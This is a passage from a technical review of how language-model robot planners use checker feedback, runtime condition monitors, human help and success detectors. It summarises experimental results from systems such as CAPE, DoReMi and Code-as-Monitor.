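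A second test isolated the model's choice of coordinates from its choice of actions. It fixed the sequence at eight steps, picking and placing four boxes, and left only the positions open. Averaged over 50 runs per method, random choice needed 109.6 tries to find a feasible set of positions, while the language model needed 10.8 without feedback and 7.9 with it.

The model's unaided guesses accounted for 98.8 of the 101.7 tries saved, because it started with sensible positions. The feedback messages saved the other 2.9, about a quarter of the tries the model needed without them. The random method was a weak baseline because it redrew all four positions every time. A program that kept the boxes that fitted and redrew only the one that didn't would probably have needed far fewer tries.

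### What a rejection message can contain

Suppose the robot's forearm would hit a kettle as the robot puts a mug on a shelf. The rejection could include more or fewer of these details.

| Content of the message | In the mug example | What the planner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | The plan failed | Which step failed, and why |
| Failed step | "Place mug on shelf" failed | Whether the cause is reach, collision or something else |
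| Cause | The step failed because of a collision | What the arm would hit |
| Colliding pair | The forearm would hit the kettle | Whether to move the kettle or approach differently |

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these levels. Its checker tests preconditions, such as whether the robot is holding the cereal before putting it in the pantry, but not geometry. When a step fails, the program adds an error message to the prompt and the language model proposes a corrective step, such as "grab cereal". The researchers tested 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes, and six tasks in two real rooms with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. People judged whether the plans would accomplish the tasks.

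| Message | Simulation: could run | Simulation: judged correct | Spot: could run | Spot: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75% | 18.3% |
| Failed step | 97.9% | 42.2% | 75% | 20.0% |
| Failed step and cause | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| The same, with three worked corrections | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |

In simulation, the content of the error message hardly mattered. Telling the model only that an action had failed worked much better than trying its next-best actions without any error message. The method without error messages produced runnable plans 76.4% of the time and needed about seven times as many corrections. A model asked for a corrective step can add an action the plan lacked, rather than only replace one candidate with another.

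Giving the cause made more difference on Spot, but that comparison covers only 12 cases, so 75% is nine cases. The judges also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The worked examples seem to have helped at least as much as the cause, perhaps because they showed the model what a good correction looks like.

*CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) included physical faults in its tests of a simulated two-armed robot that mixed ten kinds of cocktail. A rejection message could include what failed, why it failed and how to fix it, and the researchers added these parts one at a time over 600 trials. The language model had to replan less often when the messages were more detailed. Adding the cause clearly helped, but adding a suggested fix made little further difference.

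Their robot also made pizza in a kitchen where larger objects blocked the ingredients. After two collision messages, the planner put the salt on a shelf, then set down a bottle of tomato sauce to free a hand for the olives. The software could try four ways of picking up a bottle, using either hand and either of two grasps, but if all four failed, it reported the reason for only the best-ranked one. The planner might then work on that problem even if another attempt had failed for a reason that was easier to fix.

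Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, identified which two objects collided. In their system, ViLaIn-TAMP, two robot arms share a cooking table. A VLM describes the objects, the starting state and the goal in a formal language, a conventional planner finds a sequence of actions, and motion-planning software looks for movements that carry it out.

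In one case, arm B was holding a cucumber on the cutting board while arm A was supposed to fetch the knife. The software found no way for arm A to do this without a collision. It returned a comment identifying two colliding parts, a list of the steps with the fourth marked as failed, and a sentence giving the action, the arm and the cause. The comment listed arm A's upper arm and arm B's wrist, but the sentence listed arm A's camera cables and arm B's forearm. The solver probably tried several postures, each with its own collision. A planner could still conclude that the arms were in each other's way, but it should not assume that clearing one pair of parts would clear the others.

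The VLM turns such a message into a constraint, for example that arm A "CanNotReach" the knife in its holder, and the conventional planner searches again, perhaps giving the knife to arm B instead. This constraint is broader than the evidence supports. The check showed that arm A could not fetch the knife while arm B was holding the cucumber. Arm A might have been able to fetch it beforehand, but the constraint rules out that plan too because it leaves out the condition.

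ViLaIn-TAMP succeeded in 45% of trials on average without corrections, and in about 77% with up to three. The lowest result was 40%, on a task where a single arm had to move an obstacle and find somewhere free to put it. Siburian and colleagues varied the number of corrections but not the content of the messages, so their results don't show whether naming the colliding pair was more useful than giving a plainer reason.

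### Guessing the cause from a picture

Some controllers report only that a movement failed. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to look for the reason. For example, when a simulated arm fails to open a microwave, the language model writes specific questions about the scene and the VLM answers each one several times. The language model combines the answers into a diagnosis, such as a kettle in front of the door, and adds a step to move it.

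The full system completed 86% of runs across eight tasks, with ten runs per task. Without replanning, it completed 33%. Without the VLM, it completed 38%, but that figure doesn't isolate the value of diagnosis, because the VLM also found objects and identified their colours. The clearest result was on a task where the robot had to put a cube into a crate that another cube already occupied. It succeeded in nine of ten runs with the VLM and in none without it.

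A geometric checker would have identified the kettle by calculation, but a VLM has to infer the obstacle from the picture, and a mistake can lead the robot to fix the wrong thing. In one run, the VLM gave five diagnoses of a blocked movement. Three identified the kettle as the cause, one identified a cabinet door, and one was inconclusive. The language model's summary named the cabinet door, so the robot kept working on the cabinet and never moved the kettle. A majority vote would have correctly picked the kettle.

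Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a repair. In another run, the VLM correctly identified a bar across the cabinet's handles, but the language model wrote the wrong stopping condition for the movement meant to remove it, and the arm stopped too early. If the program treats this failure as proof that the bar can't be moved, it may abandon a correct plan.

*Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes HELPER, a simulated household agent that uses a more limited kind of diagnosis. A VLM compares the camera image with a fixed list of failure descriptions, such as an object blocking the way, and picks the closest match. The program then retrieves similar past failures and their solutions, and the language model writes a correction, such as stepping back or moving to another viewpoint. Removing this diagnosis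 and correction process lowered success in unfamiliar rooms from 13.7% to 12.9%.

The small effect is not surprising. Choosing the closest match from a fixed list of causes gives a wrong explanation when the true cause isn't on the list. Even a better explanation of a failed grasp helps little if the robot can't locate the object, and perception limited this agent much more than planning did. With perfect depth and object outlines, its success rose to 22.6%.

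### Repairing by fixed rule

Some faults have an obvious fix, and calling the language model again only wastes time. In Joublin and colleagues' system, if the plan puts an object somewhere before the robot has picked it up, a rule inserts the missing step. If the destination is a closed container, another rule adds steps to open it first and close it afterwards. Without any replanning, 5.7% of the cocktail plans could run. The rules alone raised this to 34.8%, and combining them with replanning in which the language model was told the cause of the failure raised it to 100%.

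The rules were also ten to a hundred times faster. The language models took about 31 seconds to produce each new plan. Joublin and colleagues left unreachable objects, obstacles and joint limits to the language model, because the right response depends on the task.

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, apply rules to geometry as well. Their system uses GPT-5.1 to plan for two arms at a table, then makes three kinds of correction:

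- If a grasp would close too far from its object, the program replaces the position with the one from the camera.
- If the two hands would come too close together, it inserts a movement that pulls back.
- If an arm or the object it holds would hit something on the way, it raises the path.

These rules are sensible defaults on an open table, but each rests on an assumption. The first assumes the camera has located the object correctly, so if the camera mislocates a cup, the robot will grasp beside it. Raising the path clears a kettle, but would drive the arm into an overhead shelf. A repaired plan therefore needs to go through the same checks as a new one. Schroder and colleagues did not measure what the three rules contributed, though users of their system can watch the corrected plan in a physics simulation before running it.

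### Refusing a motion or running something close to it

Software can reject a current model's proposals at every movement, not just once per plan. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four recent models to simulated robots and tested them on RoboColiseum, a set of manipulation tasks. At each turn, the model proposes several candidate motions in order of preference. The software runs the highest-ranked one that passes its inverse kinematics and format checks. If none passes, it returns the reasons and the model proposes again. Because the model offers several candidates, one bad target doesn't necessarily require another call to the model.

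The researchers compared this strict refusal with a softer rule on ten tasks, using GPT-6 Astra. Under the softer rule, when no exact solution exists, the arm moves as close as it can and the model corrects the difference afterwards.

| | Strict refusal | Approximate motion |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Proposals from the model, on average | 16.7 | 46.9 |
| Movement steps sent to the robot, on average | 118.8 | 159.5 |
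| Time per task, on average | 32.5 minutes | 48.3 minutes |

The extra success came from one task, picking up an object and straightening it. A single run is weak evidence that approximate motion completes more tasks. Counting also stopped once an episode had 30 inverse kinematics rejections, a limit that strict refusal reaches sooner. The difference in proposals is more convincing, since strict refusal needed nearly three times as many. Approximate motion suits a simulator better than a kitchen, because an arm that stops 2 cm from the requested position might be touching something there.

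### Proposing fewer bad plans

Good first guesses saved far more tries than feedback in the box-packing test, so it makes sense to improve them, for example by putting more of the robot's geometry in the prompt. Huang, Wang and colleagues normally include the gripper's dimensions and guidance on how its fingers make contact. When they removed this information, completed tasks fell from nine to seven out of ten, and the average number of proposals rose from 16.7 to 51.6. The model tended to keep the gripper at its original angle and try again.

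Another way is to train the model on the checker's verdicts. *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a planner that controls several robots. The model writes a plan, software tests it, and training makes rewarded plans more likely. A plan gets a positive reward only if it breaks no physical constraint and completes the task, so the model can't get one by keeping the robots still.

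The researchers trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks that included a physics simulation. Both largely outperformed much bigger models without such training. Those bigger models date from early 2025, so the result does not show how small trained models would compare with current ones.

Training with a checker lets the model learn from rejected plans in the laboratory, where a failed plan harms nothing, rather than while the robot is working. But the model won't learn to avoid problems the checker doesn't detect. If the simulated collision test leaves out cables, a plan that snags a cable earns the same reward as one that doesn't. The robot therefore still needs checks when it runs, preferably including some that weren't used in training.

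### How repair goes wrong

The invented box example showed a common failure, where the planner keeps adjusting the step that raised the error although an earlier step is to blame. Wang and colleagues saw this when their model backtracked. They prompted it to consider whether earlier, successful actions needed to be reversed, but it sometimes kept changing only the last placement. Planning from scratch avoids this by replacing the whole plan, but it also discards the parts that worked. Neither method was clearly better overall.

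A checker could make the earlier fault easier to find by reporting when the basket has no free position for the blue box. The planner would then have a reason to move the red one. The message "In collision with red box" describes only the position that the program tried. Reporting that no position is free takes more work, since the program has to try many positions or prove that none exists.

Planners also repeat failed actions. Huang, Wang and colleagues removed the record of past decisions from GPT-6 Astra's prompt in four versions of a task that involved putting a block in a box. The number of successful runs fell from four to two. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempts to place it. One of these runs lasted 208 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for the successful run with the record. The model still had current images and measurements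 of how far each movement had missed, but these didn't make up for the missing history. Any system that drops old failures to keep its prompt short runs a similar risk.

Repetition matters because a retry limit is useful only if the attempts differ. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then:

chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the test where the model chose box positions with feedback, it needed 7.9 tries on average, which implies about a 13% chance of success per try. At that rate, it would succeed 49% of the time with a limit of five attempts and 93% of the time with a limit of 20. Raising the limit doesn't help if the model keeps repeating the same plan. Each retry also gives a faulty checker another chance to accept a bad plan.

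On RoboColiseum's bowl-stacking task, all four models scored zero, mainly because failed grasps at the rim used up the available steps. More steps would probably not have helped much, since the robots needed a different way to hold the bowl.

A model can also misread the message. Some of Siburian and colleagues' repairs failed because the VLM confused a condition with its opposite, such as recording a place as free instead of occupied. The conventional planner then works correctly from a false description, and the next rejection may be harder to interpret than the first.

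Finally, a repaired plan can pass every check and still not do what the user asked. For example, a planner told that the top shelf is out of reach can pass every motion check by putting the mug on the counter instead. In Raman and colleagues' simulation, 98.3% of the plans could run when the planner was told the cause of each failure, but people judged only 42.6% correct. Of the cocktail plans that could run, 87% were correct, and the errors included missing ingredients. The program therefore has to check each revised plan against the original goal, as Wang and colleagues' loop does.

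### When the attempts run out

If no plan passes within the limit, the robot can stop, run a plan that failed its checks, or ask a person.

Stopping is usually safe before the robot has moved. Joublin and colleagues' system stops after five rounds of replanning and notifies the user. Halfway through a task, stopping may leave a pan on a hot burner or a knife in the gripper, so the robot needs a safe way to put things down before it stops.

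Running an unverified plan makes sense only when a mistake would do little harm. Verify2Act does this when no plan passes, but its robot was moving small coloured blocks. The decision also depends on why the plan was rejected. A low score from a learned model may be mistaken, and trying the plan could be the quickest way to find out. A predicted collision is a more specific warning, and running the plan anyway because no alternatives remain makes the collision check optional.

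A person can change things that the planner can't, for example by moving the kettle or accepting a different shelf. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give a language-model planner a "help" action alongside driving, detecting, picking and placing. When a step fails, the model can retry it or ask a remote operator for help. The operator takes control of the robot, does the job, and reports the result in ordinary language, for example that the towel is now on top of the other robot. The planner continues from there.

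The operator's report to the planner is essential. If the operator moved the towel without reporting it, the planner's next step might be to look for it on the floor. The weak point is that the operator is consulted only when the model's output requests it. A model that doesn't detect its own repetition may not produce that request, so a limit on repeated steps in ordinary software would be a useful backup.

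Helpers need the reason for a failure as much as planners do. In Schroder and colleagues' study, 35 people directed the two-armed robot by writing and revising instructions. Some instructions failed even though similar ones had worked, because the new plan reordered the steps and left an arm in a posture from which it couldn't reach the target. The participants didn't know the cause and found the failures frustrating. When they could see and edit individual steps, they felt more in control than with instructions alone, but they didn't complete significantly more of the task.

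The timing of a request for help also matters. HELPER asks the user whether it missed anything once it judges the task complete. Two rounds of answers raised its success rate from 13.7% to 17.5%, with few interruptions. Asking at the end works for omissions, such as a missing slice of potato, but a robot that can't find a feasible path has to ask before it moves.

Hasegawa and colleagues tested requests for help during a task with two real robots, which had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. The robots made more progress with help than without it. With easy items, they did almost as well as when people operated them throughout. The gap was larger for crumpled paper, which the detector often missed, and for empty bottles, which tended to tip over.

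## Watch for broken conditions while the robot moves

If a robot drops a mug on the way to the cupboard but checks only at the end of each step, as Inner Monologue did, it travels the rest of the way with an empty gripper and then has to go back. A constraint detector can stop the movement once the condition "the robot is holding the mug" becomes false.

### Naming conditions along with each step

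An early system of this kind came from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*. Its language model writes the conditions as well as the plan:

1. The language model chooses the next skill from the instruction and the steps so far.
2. It then lists the conditions that the skill depends on. If the robot has just picked up a box, the step "go to the table" gets the condition "robot holds box".
3. The robot starts the skill.
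4. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM receives the camera image and a question for each condition, asking whether it is satisfied. The VLM can answer only yes or no, which takes it less than 0.1 seconds.
5. A single "no" stops the skill. The program adds the broken condition to the prompt, and the language model plans again.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the robot has to stack a red block on a brown one and a green block on the red one.

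| Step | Skill | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up red | Holding red |
| 2 | Place red on brown | Red is on brown |
| 3 | Pick up green | Holding green; red is on brown |
| 4 | Place green on red | Red is on brown; green is on red |
| | *Detector: red is not on brown* | |
| 5 | Pick up green | Holding green; red is on brown |
| 6 | Place red on brown | Red is on brown |
| 7 | Pick up green | Holding green; red is on brown |
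| 8 | Place green on red | Red is on brown; green is on red |

The language model kept "red is on brown" on the list after step 2, so the detector could catch the collapse while the robot was handling the green block. A robot that only repeated failed steps would have kept trying to put the green block on a red block that had moved.

The example also has two problems. The published pseudocode checks every condition from the start of the skill, which would stop every pick immediately because "holding red" can't be true until the robot has picked up the red block. A working system has to check such conditions only when the step ends. The recovery is wrong as printed, too. Step 5 requires red to be on brown, which the detector has just found to be false, and in step 6 the robot places a red block it never picked up. Step 5 may be a copying mistake for "pick up red", but its second condition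 would still be false from the start.

### What narrow questions and early warnings each contributed

A VLM asked to describe a whole scene may omit the fact the planner needs, or word it too vaguely for the planner to use. A question about a single condition directs the VLM to that fact, and the planner can use a yes-or-no answer without interpreting it.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot. At the highest disturbance level, the robot had a 4% chance each second of dropping what it carried. In the food task, where it had to collect two to five items, 10% of its attempts to pick up an item also failed. The table gives success rates at that level. "Step-end feedback" refers to Inner Monologue in their version, which used the same VLM to describe the scene and judge success after each step.

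| Task | No feedback | Step-end feedback | Perfect step-end feedback | DoReMi | DoReMi, tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Move a box | 42% | 46% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Prepare food | 18% | 21% | 96% | 37% | 91% |

The perfect-feedback column helps separate the effects of timing and accuracy. In the obstacle task, even perfect feedback at the end of a step came too late because the robot had already hit something, so DoReMi's gain came from checking earlier. In the box task, perfect step-end feedback did as well as DoReMi, so the gap between 46% and 94% came mostly from better information, through narrower questions and repeated chances to notice a drop. Checking early mainly saved time in the box task. The robot took 37 seconds on average with the tuned detector and 61 seconds with perfect step-end feedback.

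The original detector performed poorly on the food scenes, which contained more objects. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 128 image-text pairs from five demonstrations with fruit, which raised success from 37% to 91%. The tuned detector also worked with vegetables, seafood and junk food that weren't in its training data.

In tests on a real humanoid robot, people knocked objects out of its hand or toppled its blocks. With feedback only at the end of each step, the robot succeeded in 20% of food trials and 10% of stacking trials. With DoReMi's continuous checking, it succeeded in 20% of both before the detector was tuned, and in 90% of food trials and 80% of stacking trials afterward. Continuous checking therefore helped little until the detector was accurate. The models ran on a remote server that exchanged data with the robot only once a second, so these results do not show how well checks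 every 0.2 seconds would work on a physical robot.

### Counting the detector's mistakes

Guo and colleagues report the detector's results in the food task as true and false positives and negatives, but they don't define "positive". "Positive" probably means that the condition holds, since that matches a "yes" answer and most images in a run should show nothing wrong. The counts below assume this meaning.

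| Actual state | Detector's answer | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | Yes | 78 | 99 |
| Condition holds | No (false alarm) | 27 | 6 |
| Condition broken | Yes (missed violation) | 8 | 1 |
| Condition broken | No | 25 | 32 |

Tuning cut false alarms from 27 of 105 cases (26%) to 6 (6%), and missed violations from 8 of 33 (24%) to 1 (3%). With only 33 violations in the sample, the true miss rate after tuning could be as high as about 16%.

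In the box task, the untuned detector missed 6 of 28 violations (21%) and raised no false alarms in 140 cases. The robot still succeeded 94% of the time, probably because later checks caught violations that earlier ones had missed. Later checks can't correct a false alarm, because one "no" is enough to stop the robot.

Repeated checks therefore multiply the opportunities for a false alarm. If each query has an independent false-alarm rate f, then:

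chance of no false alarm in n queries = (1 − f)ⁿ

At five queries a second, ten seconds of movement takes 50 queries for each condition. With a 6% false-alarm rate, the chance of no false alarms in those 50 queries is about 5%, and the robot would stop for no reason every 3.3 seconds on average. At the original rate of 26%, the chance of no false alarms would be about 3 in 10 million.

### Why the robot did not stop every three seconds

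The tuned system's running times suggest that false alarms disrupted it much less than this. When nothing dropped at random, it finished the food task in 27.6 seconds on average, about the same as the 27.8 seconds with perfect step-end feedback. Independent errors at 6% would have caused about eight false alarms in that time. Either the false alarms were rarer than the counts imply, or they came in clusters, or each one added very little time.

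Errors are likely to cluster because two images taken 0.2 seconds apart are nearly identical. If the robot's hand hides the block in one, it probably hides it in the next, and the VLM will probably make the same mistake. Errors can also depend on which condition the VLM is checking. In a real-robot experiment in *SkillWrapper* (2025), a VLM classified four kinds of condition correctly every time but was only 60% accurate on each of two others. With errors like these, many movements finish without a false alarm, while a few get a long series of them. Replanning doesn't help if the detector gives the same wrong answer about the new plan, so the robot can keep restarting the same step.

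A single false alarm does little harm if the planner quickly chooses the same skill again and the robot carries on. It does more harm if the planner acts on the false report, for example by sending the robot to pick up a block it is already holding. Replanning can also be slow. *VLCP* (2026) describes a system in which a large model rewrites the robot's control program at regular intervals, taking a median of 18.8 seconds. If false alarms also made that robot replan after every 3.3 seconds of movement, it would spend about 85% of its time waiting.

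The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the detector. In simulated tests of learned controllers, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared a full reset with a short recovery routine, in which the arm paused, let go of any object and backed away before trying again. The recovery routine cut the added penalty from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on the two main sets of tasks, no monitor clearly led to a lower penalty than ignoring alarms.

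### Waiting for several "no" answers

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to stop the robot only after several "no" answers in a row. The table shows the effect, using the tuned detector's error rates and assuming that each answer is independent.

| "No" answers needed in a row | Chance of a false stop in 10 seconds | Chance of catching a violation at the first opportunity | Extra delay at 5 queries a second | Extra delay at 1 query a second |
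|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | None | None |
| 2 | 15% | 94% | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 1% | 91% | 0.4 s | 2 s |

A hand moving at 50 cm a second travels another 20 cm in 0.4 seconds. That is acceptable if the robot has dropped a towel, but not if the hand is about to hit a glass. The untuned detector missed 24% of violations, so its chance of giving three correct "no" answers in a row would be only 43%.

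*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) measured this trade-off for a driving monitor that checks whether a car's planned path matches its stated reasoning. The counts here are calculated from the paper's percentages for 92 test cases, 25 of which contained a real mismatch. When a single flag was enough to raise an alarm, the monitor caught 22 mismatches and raised 16 false alarms. Requiring two flags in a row removed most of the isolated errors, leaving 15 correct detections and 2 false alarms. Requiring three reduced correct detections to 11 and left the same 2 false alarms.

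Engineers can instead set the alarm threshold using whole runs, which accounts for clustering. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm after three consecutive frames above a threshold. The threshold was set so that 5% of successful training runs raised a false alarm, which is far stricter than a 5% rate per query.

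Another way is to reword the question. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) uses five paraphrases of each question and takes a majority vote. If the answers mostly agree, the VLM also judges whether the view is good enough, and the robot can move to another viewpoint if it isn't. Rewording can correct a mistake caused by the phrasing, but all five questions use the same image, so it can't reveal a block hidden behind the gripper. The extra queries and the change of view suit a pause between steps better than a fast movement.

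### Turning conditions into code

VLMs measure angles slowly and imprecisely, so *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to write a program that measures them instead. If the robot must carry a pan of bread to the stove, GPT-4o names the next subgoal and writes two lists of conditions. One list covers what must hold during the movement, such as keeping the pan level, and the other covers what must hold at the end, such as having the pan above the stove. Keeping the lists separate avoids the problem in DoReMi's pseudocode.

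A segmentation model then marks the relevant parts of the pan and bread in images from two cameras. Using depth data, the software converts these parts into a few 3D points and joins the points into lines or surfaces. GPT-4o receives the images with these shapes drawn on them and writes a short program, which might return "false" if the pan tilts more than 15 degrees. While the robot moves, a tracker follows the points and the program repeats its calculation without calling GPT-4o again. If a condition fails, the robot stops and the planner receives the reason.

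The program can warn of trouble before anything falls, because it can measure a tilt while the bread is still in the pan. It can also use past positions to check whether an object has moved 2 cm or turned 180 degrees, which a single image can't show.

Zhou and colleagues compared the method with their own version of DoReMi.

| Test | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, 30% chance of a drop at each step | 77% | 88% |
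| Stack blocks, placement errors up to 3 cm | 40% | 63% |
| Sweep half the blocks into an area | 17% | 75% |
| Pour tea, average of four conditions | 0% | 40% |
| Real arm, objects moved or removed, average | 74% | 95% |

The tea result shows that a poor monitor can do harm. Without any monitor, the robot's controller succeeded in 17.5% of tea trials. With DoReMi it never succeeded, because the VLM could not reliably judge the teapot's tilt from one image. There were only ten trials per condition, but the difference between 0 of 40 and 7 of 40 is unlikely to be chance. In the stacking test, DoReMi also once wrongly detected that the green block had come off the red one, and the robot repeated the previous step.

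Code that checks tracked points can also miss problems. If a robot pulls a drawer in the wrong direction, there may be no movement for the tracker to measure, and the points don't capture running water or sound. The cameras must also have the relevant parts in view. With one view instead of two, average success at placing a book on a shelf fell from 65% to 40%.

The program may be wrong. Before each subgoal, the software runs every branch of the code on the current scene and has GPT-4o rewrite it if an error occurs. This can catch code that crashes, but not code that runs without errors and uses the wrong limit. For example, a tilt of 15 degrees may be safe for bread but far too much for soup. Zhou and colleagues set some limits by hand and let the VLM choose others. They left the effect of different limits in varied conditions to future work.

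### How reliably VLMs answer questions about a scene

Many systems still rely on yes-or-no questions. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs support planning this way. A conventional planner chooses the actions. Before each action, a VLM answers questions about whether the action's preconditions hold, and afterwards about whether it had the expected effects. If an answer isn't the expected one, the VLM assesses the scene again and the planner makes a new plan. The questions take the same form as DoReMi's but come between actions.

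Averaged over five open-weight models and four versions of the method, the system solved 46% of block-stacking tasks and 5% of simulated household tasks. VLMs that chose the actions themselves solved 9% of the block-stacking tasks and 34% of the household tasks. The blocks were in full view, and the stronger models were almost perfect at recognising which block was on which. In the household scenes, even the strongest model was less than 90% accurate at judging whether objects were next to each other, open or within reach.

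An episode could require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer could ruin it. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy would give only a 30% chance of getting all 120 right, and a 90% chance would require about 99.9% accuracy. A wrong "no" about a precondition could leave the planner unable to proceed, while a wrong "yes" led it to attempt the same impossible action repeatedly. Having the models reason step by step before answering made no consistent difference.

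Newer models are better, but the best ones are too slow for rapid checks. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave several models 80 questions about whether a robot's last action had made progress. GPT-6 Astra answered 76% correctly but took 8.7 seconds per query on average across the whole test, long enough for a robot to finish carrying a mug to a shelf. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model built for speed, took 0.28 seconds but was right only 55% of the time.

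Li and colleagues chose the faster model for their system and ran it in the background as a monitor while the robot moved. An alarm cancels the waiting commands, but only after the current short action ends. The program also discards answers that arrive after an attempt ends, so an old alarm can't interrupt the next attempt. In one real trial, the monitor detected that the gripper was over a bowl instead of the blue cube, and the robot corrected its position. The researchers tested the system without its planner, its replanning and its success check, but not without the monitor, so the monitor's contribution is unknown.

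### Deciding whether a change needs a new plan

A fast detector can signal when to call the slow model. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks objects and their poses more than 20 times a second. If an object appears or disappears, or the user changes the goal, the robot stops and a VLM makes a new plan. The tracker looks only for objects on a list prepared in advance, so it would not react to an unlisted kettle. The rule would also miss a mug that slips from the gripper but stays in view, because the mug has neither appeared nor disappeared.

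Replanning after every change is also wasteful. Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, studied robots that discover hidden objects as they work, for example on opening a container. Their program first checks whether the remaining plan already deals with the object. If it doesn't, the program requests a correction in only two cases:

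- The object is part of the task and isn't yet where it should be.
- The object is irrelevant to the task but occupies a space that a later step needs.

A phone therefore triggers a correction only if it's lying where a mug has to go. While a VLM writes the correction, the robot continues with steps that don't involve the affected objects or places. Urgent corrections go to the front of the plan, and others go later.

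The system completed 92.1% of 140 simulated trials, compared with 45.0% for Inner Monologue, the best of four earlier methods. When the program instead replanned for every newly visible object, success in four kitchen tasks stayed at 95%, but average model calls rose from 4.2 to 5.5 and planning took 64 seconds longer. Adding every correction to the end of the plan cut success on those tasks to 52.5%, because the robot might try to place a mug before moving the phone.

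Continuing to work during replanning reduced the average wait for a correction in the kitchen by only 9 seconds, from 127 to 118, because the robot soon ran out of unaffected steps. Avoiding a needless model call saved much more, since the median call took 92 seconds. The simulator supplied the objects' locations and visibility, and the program checked for discoveries only between actions. The rule therefore still needs a separate detector for problems during a movement, such as a mug slipping.

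*MoMaStage* (2026) combines the two kinds of check. Sensors in the robot's body run continuously, but the system replans only when the outcome of a skill invalidates the remaining steps.

### Who checks the conditions?

All these detectors depend on someone, or some model, choosing the right conditions. If the language model lists "holding the mug" but not "keeping the mug upright", the robot can spill the tea without breaking any listed condition. A condition can also be wrong for the step. Requiring a teapot to stay level makes sense while the robot carries it but would stop every attempt to pour.

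The chance of catching a problem is therefore the product of two probabilities:

chance of catching it = p(the model named the condition) × p(the detector notices, given that it was named)

If the model generates the right condition for 80% of possible problems and the detector catches 97% of those, the robot detects about 78% of all problems. A perfect detector would raise that only to 80%.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how often their language models named the right conditions. Readers can't infer this from the success rates either, because the researchers chose the disturbances, and most had an obvious matching condition, such as "the robot is holding the box" for a dropped box. A robot in a real kitchen will face problems that nobody chose in advance.

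Converting a condition into reliable code doesn't solve this. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, concludes that written rules can give strong guarantees only if the rules, the estimated state of the scene and the assumptions about its physics match the task. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) similarly argues that filters that correct a robot's actions as it moves can block only the violations their model can predict.

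A program can easily catch some mistakes before the robot moves by testing every condition at the start of a step. A condition that is already false is either wrong, meant for the end of the step, or a sign that the scene has changed. This test would have flagged step 5 of the block-stacking example, but it can't find a condition that is missing from the list.

Engineers can cover the most predictable omissions by attaching fixed conditions to each skill. For example, every carrying skill could include a grip check based on the width between the fingers, even if the language model doesn't list one. The detector could also report "unknown" when it lacks evidence, like one monitor that Qin and colleagues describe. DoReMi's VLM, by contrast, has to answer yes or no even if the gripper hides the block.

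Testers can find the remaining gaps by causing faults that the language model has not been told about, such as tilting a full cup, closing the cupboard door or putting a kettle in the way. For each fault that goes unnoticed, the log should show whether the relevant condition was on the list. If it was, the detector needs work, but a better detector would still have missed a fault whose condition was not listed.

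## Judge whether each step succeeded

A robot can close its gripper beside a mug, lift its arm and finish the skill without raising an error, because every joint reached its target angle. Unless something checks the result, the planner then sends the robot to the cupboard without the mug. A success detector does this check after each step.

### What the detector receives and what happens next

A detector needs at least the instruction and one image of the result. Guardian, the before-and-after checker that Pacaud and colleagues trained, can use images from several cameras. Other detectors use video. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained one that takes ten frames of the attempt, plus a final frame from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On robots and laboratories outside its training data, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 89%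 of the time, compared with 78% when it had only the final frames.

Some detectors receive more than images. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, gave a simulated robot's detector information about which objects were touching. Its prompt defined success by these contacts, so the robot has picked up the mug if the mug touches the gripper but not the table. The detector could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

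After a "yes", the planner goes on to the next step. After a "no", the robot repeats the skill or the planner writes a new plan. Guardian also writes an explanation, which the program adds to the planner's prompt, and the robot can retry up to three times.

Even accurate judgments can help a robot recover from only some failures. In *Language Movement Primitives* (Dai, Christie and colleagues, 2026), a person judged each step of 31 tabletop tasks. When a step failed, the person described the mistake, and the robot tried again from the same starting arrangement, up to three times. Success rose from 54% to 65%, so about three-quarters of the failures remained. For example, the robot never drew a five-pointed star, even with corrections. An automatic judge would be less reliable, and in a real kitchen the robot would have to retry without anyone putting the objects back first.

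### Balanced accuracy

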